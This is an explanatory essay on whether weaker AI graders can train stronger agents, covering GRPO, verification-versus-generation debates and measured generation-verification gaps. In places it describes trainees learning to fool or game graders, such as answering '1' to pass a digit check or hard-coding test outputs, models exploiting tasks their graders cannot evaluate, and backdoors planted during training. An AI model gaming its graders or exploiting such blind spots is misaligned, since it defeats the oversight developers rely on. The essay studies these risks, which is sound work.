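# Is verification easier than generation, and can a weaker AI grader therefore train a stronger agent?

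## The argument and how AI-graded training works

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to train them to do mathematics, write code and act as agents. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and observations on one task.

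The trainee is the model that makes the attempts and that the algorithm updates. The grader scores the attempts, and may be a program, a model or a person. A program used as a grader, such as a test suite for code, is called a checker, and a language model used as a grader is called a judge. Human graders are slow and expensive, and people lose the ability to tell good work from bad as tasks get harder. Judges are cheap, but a developer trying to train the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to grade it, so the judge can be at most as capable as the trainee.

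### The argument

One line of reasoning holds that this need not matter:

1. Judging an attempt at a task takes less ability than producing a good one.
2. The grades of a weaker model therefore carry information about attempts that it could not have made itself.
3. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.
4. So a trainee can learn from a weaker model's grades and come to exceed its grader.

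Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. One of his examples is that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, which would mean that many formal problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Another is that spectators can tell who is winning a match even if they lack the skill to play in it. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

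If a conference accepts one paper in four, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of papers, so the 77% agreement shows that the reviews carry some signal, but less than it first suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right, since reviewers with the same blind spot will agree too.

Leike himself named exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, while recognising that a block of data is an encrypted dog is very hard. Verification therefore only tends to be easier than generation. How far this holds for a given task depends partly on whether an objectively right answer exists and how fast one can check it, two of the conditions that the AI researcher Jason Wei lists.

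In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike used an example from programming. If a language model writes an entire code base, a person who has to approve it will probably miss some subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which it fails, the person can check that case and confirm the bug with far less effort than finding it would have taken. Leike wants to build on this with a method he calls recursive reward modelling, in which people train an assistant on tasks they can grade reliably, use it to help them grade harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat.

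The example involves writing the code, finding the bug and confirming it. Confirming is the easy part, but a grader that works alone also has to find the bug, and Leike grants that the assistant may not find every problem. The example therefore makes a good case for trusting a grader's rejections but a weaker one for trusting its approvals, because a confirmed bug is a much better reason to reject the code than the absence of reported bugs is to accept it.

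The argument has a further gap, because judging can be easier than generating and still be too hard for a weaker model. Leike's essay compares evaluators and generators of similar ability: if evaluation is easier, people with AI assistance have an advantage over an AI about as smart as they are. When the grader is weaker, the argument holds only on tasks where judging is easier by enough to make up for the difference in ability. For example, a club chess player can see that a grandmaster has won, but may not know which of two quiet grandmaster moves was better.

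The grades of a grader that only accepts or rejects carry information whenever it accepts a larger share of correct attempts (its true positive rate) than of wrong ones (its false positive rate). This condition doesn't require the grader to be able to solve the task itself. Suppose the trainee makes 100 attempts, 20 of them correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct attempts and 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 18 correct attempts and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the attempts it accepts are correct, compared with 20% of all attempts.

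The result depends on how often the trainee succeeds. If only one attempt in 100 is correct, the same grader rewards about eleven wrong attempts for every correct one, even though a correct attempt is still nine times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. This happens on the hard tasks where developers most want progress.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model. In one step the trainee receives a task and samples a group of *G* attempts at it, say eight. The grader gives each attempt a reward *r*. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then computes an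 advantage for each attempt, which measures how far the attempt did better or worse than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the grader accepts two of the eight attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update makes the tokens of accepted attempts more probable and those of rejected attempts less probable. To keep the change small, training limits how much an update can gain from shifting any token's probability, and usually penalizes drifting away from a fixed reference model. Training then moves on to the next task.

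Because each attempt is compared only with others in its group, every attempt gets an advantage of zero if the grader accepts all eight or none, and the trainee learns nothing from the task. So the trainee can't start learning from a task until the grader accepts at least one of its attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger on tasks where nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. An accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of the eight accepted, compared with +1.73 if two are. A single accepted attempt on a hard task therefore has a strong effect on the trainee, whether or not the grader was right to accept it.

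The formula has no term for whether an answer is actually correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. It interprets those studies as showing that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the trainee can learn to trigger may stall or wreck it.

Training might only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, without teaching it anything new. Researchers test this with pass@K, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *K* attempts. If training adds no new ability, the untrained model should catch up as *K* grows. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared trained and untrained agents built from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.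 The trained agents stayed ahead as *K* increased, under three different training algorithms. This supports the claim that reinforcement can produce new abilities, at least in small models. The rewards came from task outcomes, though, so the study did not test whether a weaker judge could have supplied them.

To show that a weaker grader can train an agent that is already stronger, an experiment has to show that the grader's feedback made the agent better than it was before training. Outperforming the grader after training isn't evidence of this, because the agent could do that from the start.

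### Four kinds of grading

How much work the premise about judging has to do depends on what the grader has to go on.

In the most favourable case, the grader runs a program to check the trainee's work. It runs the trainee's code against a set of tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. This requires no understanding of the task during grading, because that understanding went into writing the tests or the formal statement of the theorem before training began. The grades are therefore only as good as the tests or the formal statement. Lean, for example, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

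Comparing an answer with a reference answer is nearly as mechanical. The remaining difficulty is mostly format. A crude string matcher may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, so some developers use a language model for the comparison. A weak grader can do this job because someone has already solved the problem.

Training with checkers and answer keys therefore supports only part of the argument. A string matcher cannot solve equations, yet string matchers have helped train very strong mathematical reasoners, so in one sense a grader can be weaker than its trainee. But the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the people or models that wrote the tests and keys. These successes show how much a trainee can learn from accurate grades, but not whether a weaker model can produce such grades by its own judgement. Evidence on that question has to come from tasks that have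 no test suite or answer key.

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, and a judge scores the attempt on each of them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes rubrics as a common interface for grading "semi-verifiable" work, from clinical dialogue to the reproduction of research papers. Splitting one large verdict into many small ones plausibly makes each of them easier for a weak judge. But the judge can apply every criterion correctly and still misgrade the attempt if the rubric leaves out something that matters. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-guided judge to choose training examples for software agents and reported that the gains did not require an expert-level grader, since "strong verification ability alone" was enough. That result is encouraging for the argument, but the judge selected examples for the agent to imitate and did not score attempts during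 reinforcement learning. A weaker model might also lack strong verification ability.

The remaining kind of judge has no test, answer key or rubric. It reads an essay or a research proposal and decides from its own knowledge whether it is good. Here the argument depends entirely on the premise that judging is easier than generating. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that his colleagues had made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He was unsure why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning.

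Agents can make any of these kinds of grading harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, discusses cases in which the reward is harder to verify than the task, the reverse of the argument's premise. A grader of agents needs both an accurate record of what the agent did and current evidence about the world. If the agent searched outdated web pages, a grader that has only an accurate log of the search will reward an outdated fact. A grader that checks the facts carefully against the live web may still credit the agent with actions that never took place if the log is misleading.

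### Graders in current use

The technical reports of 2026 describe a mixture of approaches. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) treats rule-based checkers and test cases as sufficient for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the older kind of reward model, a network that learns from human ratings to output a single number, with a judge that uses rubrics to score whole trajectories. The same network makes the attempts and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system that splits a task among sub-agents working in parallel. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the coordinating model is rewarded for the outcome of the task, with two auxiliary rewards for real speed-up and for sub-agents that finish their work. The developers reduce both auxiliary rewards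 to zero during training so that the model cannot gain reward by launching unnecessary sub-agents. The same paper cautions that the Kimi team has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method. According to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, researchers at Anthropic used synthetic reward-modelling data, along with other training data, to stop agents from misbehaving in ways such as blackmail. DeepSeek's method is the closest of these to the argument, but its judge is as strong as the trainee, so its success would be little evidence about a judge that is clearly weaker.

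### Capability and trust

A judge only has to read a trajectory and return a score. It does not have to pursue a goal for hours, recover from setbacks or plan around obstacles, though the agent it grades may be learning to do all of these. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on agent tasks with contexts of up to a million tokens. If the argument holds, models with little capacity for sustained goal pursuit could help to train successors with much more of it. A developer who considers today's models safe because they lose track of their goals on long tasks could not assume that the models they help to train will share this weakness. Besides grades, the developer also needs suitable tasks, computing power and an agent that sometimes succeeds.

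If weaker systems can evaluate the work of stronger ones, people might also keep control of systems whose work they could not check unaided. In a 2022 essay, Leike proposed building an AI that helps with alignment research, and counted it as an advantage that it "doesn't need a lot of agency".

This hope rests on a stronger claim than the four numbered steps support. Their conclusion is that a weaker grader can make a trainee more capable. Whether people can trust the resulting agent depends on how it behaves in the cases that the grader got wrong or never saw. Suppose a judge grades code well in general but always overlooks one kind of security flaw. Its trainee may become a much better programmer by any ordinary measure and still write that flaw into everything, because no grade ever discouraged it. Grades that are right more often than not can be enough to improve capability, but trust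 depends on which grades are wrong and whether the trainee can find them.

Most of Leike's own caveats concern trust. In 2022 he wrote that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. His example was a malicious system that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness during training. An evaluator who doesn't know the trick will miss it. He also doubted that reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer doesn't dare run it. By January 2026 he thought the evidence showed that developers could manage the misbehaviour that had come with more reinforcement learning, but he added that they were still working "on easy mode", with models whose outputs people can read and understand. In his talk, he called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open part of the scheme. He worried that a model might learn to recognise which tasks its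 graders can't evaluate, and act without constraint on those.

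## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

Leike's first example to support the claim that checking is easier than producing came from computational complexity, the study of how much computation it takes to solve problems. This is the most precise version of the claim, but it proves less than it seems to.

### The analogy with NP

Checking a completed sudoku means confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are unchanged. This takes a few minutes and no skill. Solving the puzzle is harder. A grid with 25 clues has 56 empty cells, which gives about 10<sup>53</sup> ways to fill them. A good solver rules out nearly all of these quickly, but as grids get larger, the search eventually becomes enormous for every known method. Factoring is similar. Finding that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some searching, but confirming it takes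 one multiplication.

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Formally, a problem *L* is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checking procedure *V* and a polynomial *p* such that, for every input *x*,

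$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1$$

For sudoku, *x* is the printed puzzle, *L* is the set of puzzles that have a solution, *w* is a completed grid, and *V* checks the rows, columns, boxes and clues.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the certificate. So checking is never harder than solving if the checker is as capable as the solver. A weaker grader can't fall back on solving the problem itself. The belief Leike cited, that NP also contains problems outside P, is unproved.

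A proof that P ≠ NP would still not settle much about graders. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the proof would show that some of those problems are hard to solve. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has objected to the analogy on these grounds, arguing that people who think about P and NP are considering problems already selected for easy checking. Whether judging a research plan is easier than writing one depends on whether research plans resemble those problems, which complexity theory doesn't address.

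The definition also requires a certificate only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows an equally short kind of proof that works for every puzzle that has no solution. Code review has a similar asymmetry, since it is easier to prove that code has a bug than to prove that it has none.

### The halting counterexample

Wentworth also offered a task where checking is harder than producing. The producer has to write a program that halts, which means that it finishes instead of running forever. A single line that prints "hello" is enough. The checker has to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

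The checker can run the program, and has its answer if the program stops. But a program that is still running after an hour might stop in the next minute or never.

Critics replied that a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. One compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

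This reply holds up well against a trainee if the grader can confirm what it accepts. Suppose a grader runs each program for ten seconds and accepts it only if it stops in that time. As long as the trainee can't tamper with the clock, no amount of training will produce an endless program that passes. But the grader also rejects every program that needs eleven seconds to finish. More generally, a grader that rejects whatever it can't confirm limits the trainee to work that the grader can follow. If the grader is weak, this could exclude some of a stronger trainee's best work.

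A judge that reads an essay has no equivalent of the ten-second run. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) distinguished work that leaves a reviewer unsure, which the reviewer can send back, from work whose flaw the reviewer misses while feeling sure about it. Strictness helps only with the first kind. Suppose a strict judge accepts 30% of correct attempts and 0.1% of wrong ones, and the trainee gets one attempt in 100 right. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 30 correct ones and about 10 wrong ones, which is a very good ratio for such a hard task. But if those ten share a feature that the trainee can learn to produce, such as an appeal to a theorem that doesn't exist, training will make that feature more common, and the 0.1% rate, which described only the attempts made before training, will no longer hold.

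Critics also replied that the impossibility comes from having to handle every program, whereas someone overseeing an AI only has to assess the output in front of them. But even a single program can be hard to assess. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt on finding one. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture since 1742. The customer can refuse such a program, so this second reply depends on the right to reject.

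Defenders of the counterexample answered that a checker must again handle every input when an adversary picks the input. They argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, they said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critics replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work only requires a decent chance of catching bad work.

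Training makes accepted attempts more likely, whatever the grader's reason for accepting them, so a trainee can learn to fool the grader without wanting to. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to hand alignment research to AI systems, argues that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer automatically rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. The grader doesn't have to handle every possible input, but it does have to handle whatever attempts training leads the trainee towards, which may be atypical and which nobody can list beforehand.

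Some sceptics go further and argue that, of all the possible ten-page documents that would convince a given reviewer, only a tiny fraction are also sound, because soundness is an extra, complicated condition. A search for convincing documents should therefore mostly turn up unsound ones. But this argument applies equally to human authors who want to impress a reviewer, and their work is not almost all persuasive nonsense. Neither people nor language models pick documents at random, so the count matters less than whether the trainee, starting from what it can already do, finds it easier to learn the real skill or how to fool the reviewer.

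Critics also pointed out that hidden flaws are often easy to confirm once someone has found them. One critic had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks after someone pointed them out. Defenders replied that people would rarely notice the cases where this fails, and that juries often go wrong even with a lawyer on each side to point out flaws. Either way, the critics' observation is about graders that have help, for instance from a second model that argues against the trainee.

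### Air conditioners and refrigerators

The premise probably appeals to most people more because of everyday experience than because of complexity theory. People constantly choose, buy and use things they couldn't make. Wentworth thinks this experience is evidence against the premise. His original example was a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window. This lowers the pressure in the room, so warm outside air seeps in through gaps elsewhere. A second hose would fix the problem, but Wentworth argued that manufacturers gain little by adding one because buyers feel the cool air and don't notice the leak.

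Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for the view that verification is easier than generation, disputed the example. He estimated the efficiency loss at 25–30% and noted that official ratings already accounted for the leak. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth announced a test on his own machine with a second hose made of cardboard. He predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50%, while Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%.

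Both were wrong. According to Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), the second hose increased the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room had also stayed about 13°F cooler than outdoors with the machine off, which means that much of the measured difference did not come from the air conditioner. Using the room with the machine off as the baseline, Wentworth found that the machine on high cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, roughly the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it in advance, but he still concluded that unnoticed defects are common. One commenter objected that the product worked, since a single hose had brought the room down to about 66°F on a hot day.

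Checking one property of one air conditioner took a long argument and an experiment with thermometers all over a bedroom, and the agreed measure still turned out to capture mostly something else. That was a lot of work for a check, but far less than designing and manufacturing an air conditioner.

In his 2024 essay, Wentworth extended the point to refrigerators, keyboards, desks and most other things in his house. He expected that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed that would have been cheap to avoid. In the comments he gave the example of a badly placed screen, which makes its owner's neck ache hours later with no obvious cause. Other commenters replied that they could tell whether a chair was comfortable or a water bottle was watertight, even though they couldn't make either one.

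One commenter objected that Wentworth's essay argued against the claim that verification is *easy*, when the claim in dispute was that verification is *easier than* generation. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against the comparative claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaws. This objection seems right, and the examples of everyday goods support the comparative claim. Wentworth replied that outsourcing delivers the properties that are easy to check, and that these rarely include everything important. If even one necessary property is hard to check, it becomes the bottleneck.

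These positions are compatible, and together they describe fairly well how a grader shapes a trainee. Buyers who test only whether a refrigerator gets cold will end up with refrigerators that get cold, without having to build one themselves. But their choices give manufacturers no reason to fix a door seal that fails after three years. The analogy is only loose evidence about AI, because manufacturers also have to worry about returns, regulators and lawsuits, while a trainee gets only the feedback that its developers build into training.

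Wentworth also said he couldn't write down a formal test for which refrigerator was best by his own long-term values, which is a separate problem from hidden parts. Another commenter pointed out that the choice isn't a computational problem until someone specifies what counts as a right answer. Until then, extra computing power would not help a grader with it.

Christiano objected to how the debate presented him. In a comment on *Preregistration*, he restated his predictions and views "to avoid misrepresentation". He described his original comment as nitpicking a claim that was "not super central", and thought the dispute mattered to his views on AI alignment only to the extent that society's general failure to fix its problems matters there. Wentworth had warned that none of the participants had endorsed his summaries. The 2024 essay still attributed to Christiano the belief that verification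 is generally easy, which Wentworth acknowledged was stronger than Christiano's own slogan. Christiano did not respond there, but other readers called the description inaccurate, and one said that Christiano considers it hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. The examples are evidence against the idea that checking is generally easy, but Christiano may never have held that view.

### Wei's verifier's law

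In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei assumes that the relative difficulty of checking and producing varies, and compares tasks. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Answering a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, can require browsing hundreds of websites, but checking a proposed answer is often much faster.

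For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as producing. The obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. For some tasks, checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

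In the Instagram example, whether the layperson can easily check the app depends on which property they are checking. They can see that photos load and messages arrive, but not whether a stranger could read those messages.

From such cases Wei draws what he calls the verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense:

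- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalability:** the grader can check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the grade follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- **Continuous reward:** the grader can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

When a task meets these conditions, training can make many updates that each carry a lot of information. Continuous reward matters most on hard problems, where every attempt in a group may fail and a ranking would still separate better failures from worse ones. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems also gives a continuous score. That score is useful for measuring progress, but it can't help train an agent on a problem where every attempt fails.

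His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and improves those that score well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can measure any proposed packing immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer, so the problem meets all five conditions. The system also doesn't need to learn anything that carries over to other problems, since a good packing is valuable in itself.

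The verifier's law is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. It has no unit for verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks which fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Factoring the product of two well-chosen large primes meets every condition except continuous reward. It has an objective answer and an instant, noiseless check, but a wrong factor gives no hint of how close it was. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number once it is long enough. This doesn't contradict the law, which covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but developers often don't know in advance which tasks those are.

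### Preparing the check in advance

Developers can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it in advance, which Wei describes as front-loading the work. Once someone has added the two 900-digit numbers, a grader only needs to compare digits. If a developer spends two hours preparing an answer key and uses it to grade 10,000 attempts, that is less than a second of preparation per attempt. Test suites do the same for code. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but running it against prepared cases is fast, and the programming-exercise site LeetCode grades submissions this way. Sometimes preparation helps but doesn't cover every correct answer. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a grader could use a list of famous players, but a correct answer might be a player who isn't on it.

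Learning how to check something can take more effort than producing it. By one rough guess, designing the encryption standard AES took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the attacks a cipher must withstand. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

Some problems can be built backwards from their answers, so whoever prepares the answer key never has to solve them. Multiplying two large primes produces a factoring problem with a known answer, and a sudoku setter can start from a full grid and remove digits. A weak model can use this method to set problems that it couldn't solve and grade the answers perfectly. It is hard to imagine how the method would work for a request like "write a good research proposal".

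A test suite is less complete than an answer key because it covers only some of the inputs that a program might receive. Wei therefore asks for tests with "ample coverage". A program that stores the expected outputs for the tested inputs passes every test but may be useless on any other input.

### Three different claims

"Checking is easier than producing" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the others.

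Verification can be easier than generation in the sense that checking work takes less time or computation than producing it. A mathematician may need a week to referee a proof that took a colleague a year. That time saving is little use to a first-year student, who couldn't follow the proof in any amount of time.

Checking is easier than producing in one sense if a less able judge can do it. For example, running a program to see whether it stops takes no understanding, although it may take much longer than writing the program did.

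It can also mean that the check **stays reliable under optimisation**, and still separates good work from bad after a trainee has had thousands of rounds of reward in which to find its weaknesses.

The sudoku check has all three properties, but casting out nines, an old schoolroom method for checking multiplication, has only two. The checker adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. For 47 × 86, 47 becomes 11 and then 2, and 86 becomes 14 and then 5. The product of 2 and 5 is 10, which becomes 1. The proposed answer, 4,042, also becomes 10 and then 1, so it passes. For two 900-digit numbers, long multiplication takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications, while this check mostly involves adding up about 3,600 digits, and a child who has never learned long multiplication can do it. The check accepts every correct answer and catches about eight in nine random mistakes.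 But a trainee rewarded for passing it could stop multiplying and answer "1" to 47 × 86, which also passes.

P ≠ NP, if true, means that for some problems, checking a solution takes less computation than finding one. For a weaker grader to train a stronger agent, the grader must also be capable of doing the check, and the check must keep working while the agent optimises against it.

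## How the gap is measured in language models

Researchers can measure how well a model judges by having it filter attempts at a task. One model makes many attempts, the grader discards some, and the researchers compare the accuracy of the remaining attempts with the accuracy of all of them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this improvement in accuracy, called the generation-verification gap, and measures it in seven families of open models.

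### The definition

The generator is the model that makes the attempts. It becomes a trainee only if someone then trains it on the grades, and several of the studies below skip that step.

Write *f* for the generator and *g* for the grader. Each attempt *y* at a task *x* has a true score *u*(*x*, *y*), for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *A*(*f*) is the average true score of the generator's attempts over all tasks. The grader can't see the true score, so it assigns a score of its own, *û<sub>g</sub>*(*x*, *y*). A function *w* turns the grader's score into a weight, and the weights change how often each attempt appears:

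$$f_g(y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\cdot w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big)$$

In the simplest case, *w* is 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the grader keeps some attempts and throws the others away. The gap is the difference this makes to the average true score:

$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g)=A(f_g)-A(f)$$

If 40% of all attempts are correct and 55% of the attempts the grader keeps are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap must be positive if the weights correlate positively with the true scores on every task. But even a perfect grader has a gap of zero if the generator's attempts at each task are all equally good. The gap can be negative if the grader tends to keep the worse attempts.

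A generator that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each task by the room for improvement and then averages over tasks:

$$\operatorname{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{A_x(f_g)-A_x(f)}{u_{\max}-A_x(f)}\right]$$

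Here *A<sub>x</sub>* is the average true score on task *x* and *u*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score. Going from 50% to 55% on a task is a relative gap of 10%, while going from 90% to 95% is a relative gap of 50%.

Measuring how much a model improves after training on the attempts it accepted would also capture other effects of training. When Song and colleagues trained two Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters this way, accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain. The models had also learned to write their answers in the format that the benchmark required. The gap excludes this effect because it is calculated from attempts that already exist.

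### Where models have a gap

In the main experiments, each model made 128 attempts at every question and graded each of its own attempts once. Song and colleagues tried several grading methods. In one, the grade was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.

On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models lacked a positive gap under nearly all of these methods, although they solved some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap if they reasoned before giving a verdict. When the models gave scores from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to pre-train them. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison, a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters had a gap of 5.3 points and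 one with 72 billion had a gap of only 2.4, presumably because the larger model made fewer errors to filter out.

These figures are somewhat inflated because Song and colleagues reported results for the thresholds that worked best. Finding those thresholds requires some correct answers, which a developer who relies on a judge may not have.

Song and colleagues found a sizeable gap on sudokus only in the largest model they tested, even though sudokus are easy to check. They used 288 small puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. To check a sudoku, a language model still has to go through the rows and columns without making a mistake. Song and colleagues also suspect that the pre-training data contained many examples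 of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudokus.

On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, all the gaps were below one point. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that rereading an answer gives a model no factual knowledge it lacked when it answered.

### Recognising facts

A later study, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), found large gaps between verifying facts and generating them. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure when asked and whether it could tell the right cure from a wrong one. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. At one stage, they judged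 answers well above chance but could hardly ever produce the right one. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they also kept their ability to recognise the original facts better than their ability to recall them.

The pattern also appears in much larger models. When Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they gave it a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

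This fits with the trivia result because the two studies used different wrong answers. In the trivia experiment, each model filtered its own answers, and a model that is mistaken about a fact will tend to give the wrong answer and then accept it. Davidson and colleagues supplied answers from outside the model. A model that can't recall a fact may still recognise it when another model states it, so a separate grader could help on factual questions where self-grading doesn't. How much it would help depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a trainee's mistakes will usually be plausible ones like "London".

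Davidson and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on a changed version of a fact gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to check. Similarly, on the American singles chart, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A grader with this weakness would reward some out-of-date answers.

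### Why self-improvement slows down

If a model's accepted attempts are better than its average attempt, it can train on them, improve, and repeat. Song and colleagues tried this with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. Their answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, possibly because they failed to recognise some rare correct answers and training then made those answers less likely.

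Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, proposed a simple mathematical model of this slowdown. It tracks the uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, *U<sub>s</sub>*, and of the answers it selects after grading several, *U<sub>v</sub>*. Uncertainty here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its answer, so lower is better. The difference *G* = *U<sub>s</sub>* − *U<sub>v</sub>* is the solver-verifier gap, and it drives both kinds of improvement:

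$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha\,(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta\,(kG-b)$$

The constants *k* and *b* describe how strongly the gap drives learning. Sun and colleagues assume that *α* is larger than *β*, which means that the ordinary answers improve faster than the selected ones and gradually catch up. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for *G* alone, with the solution

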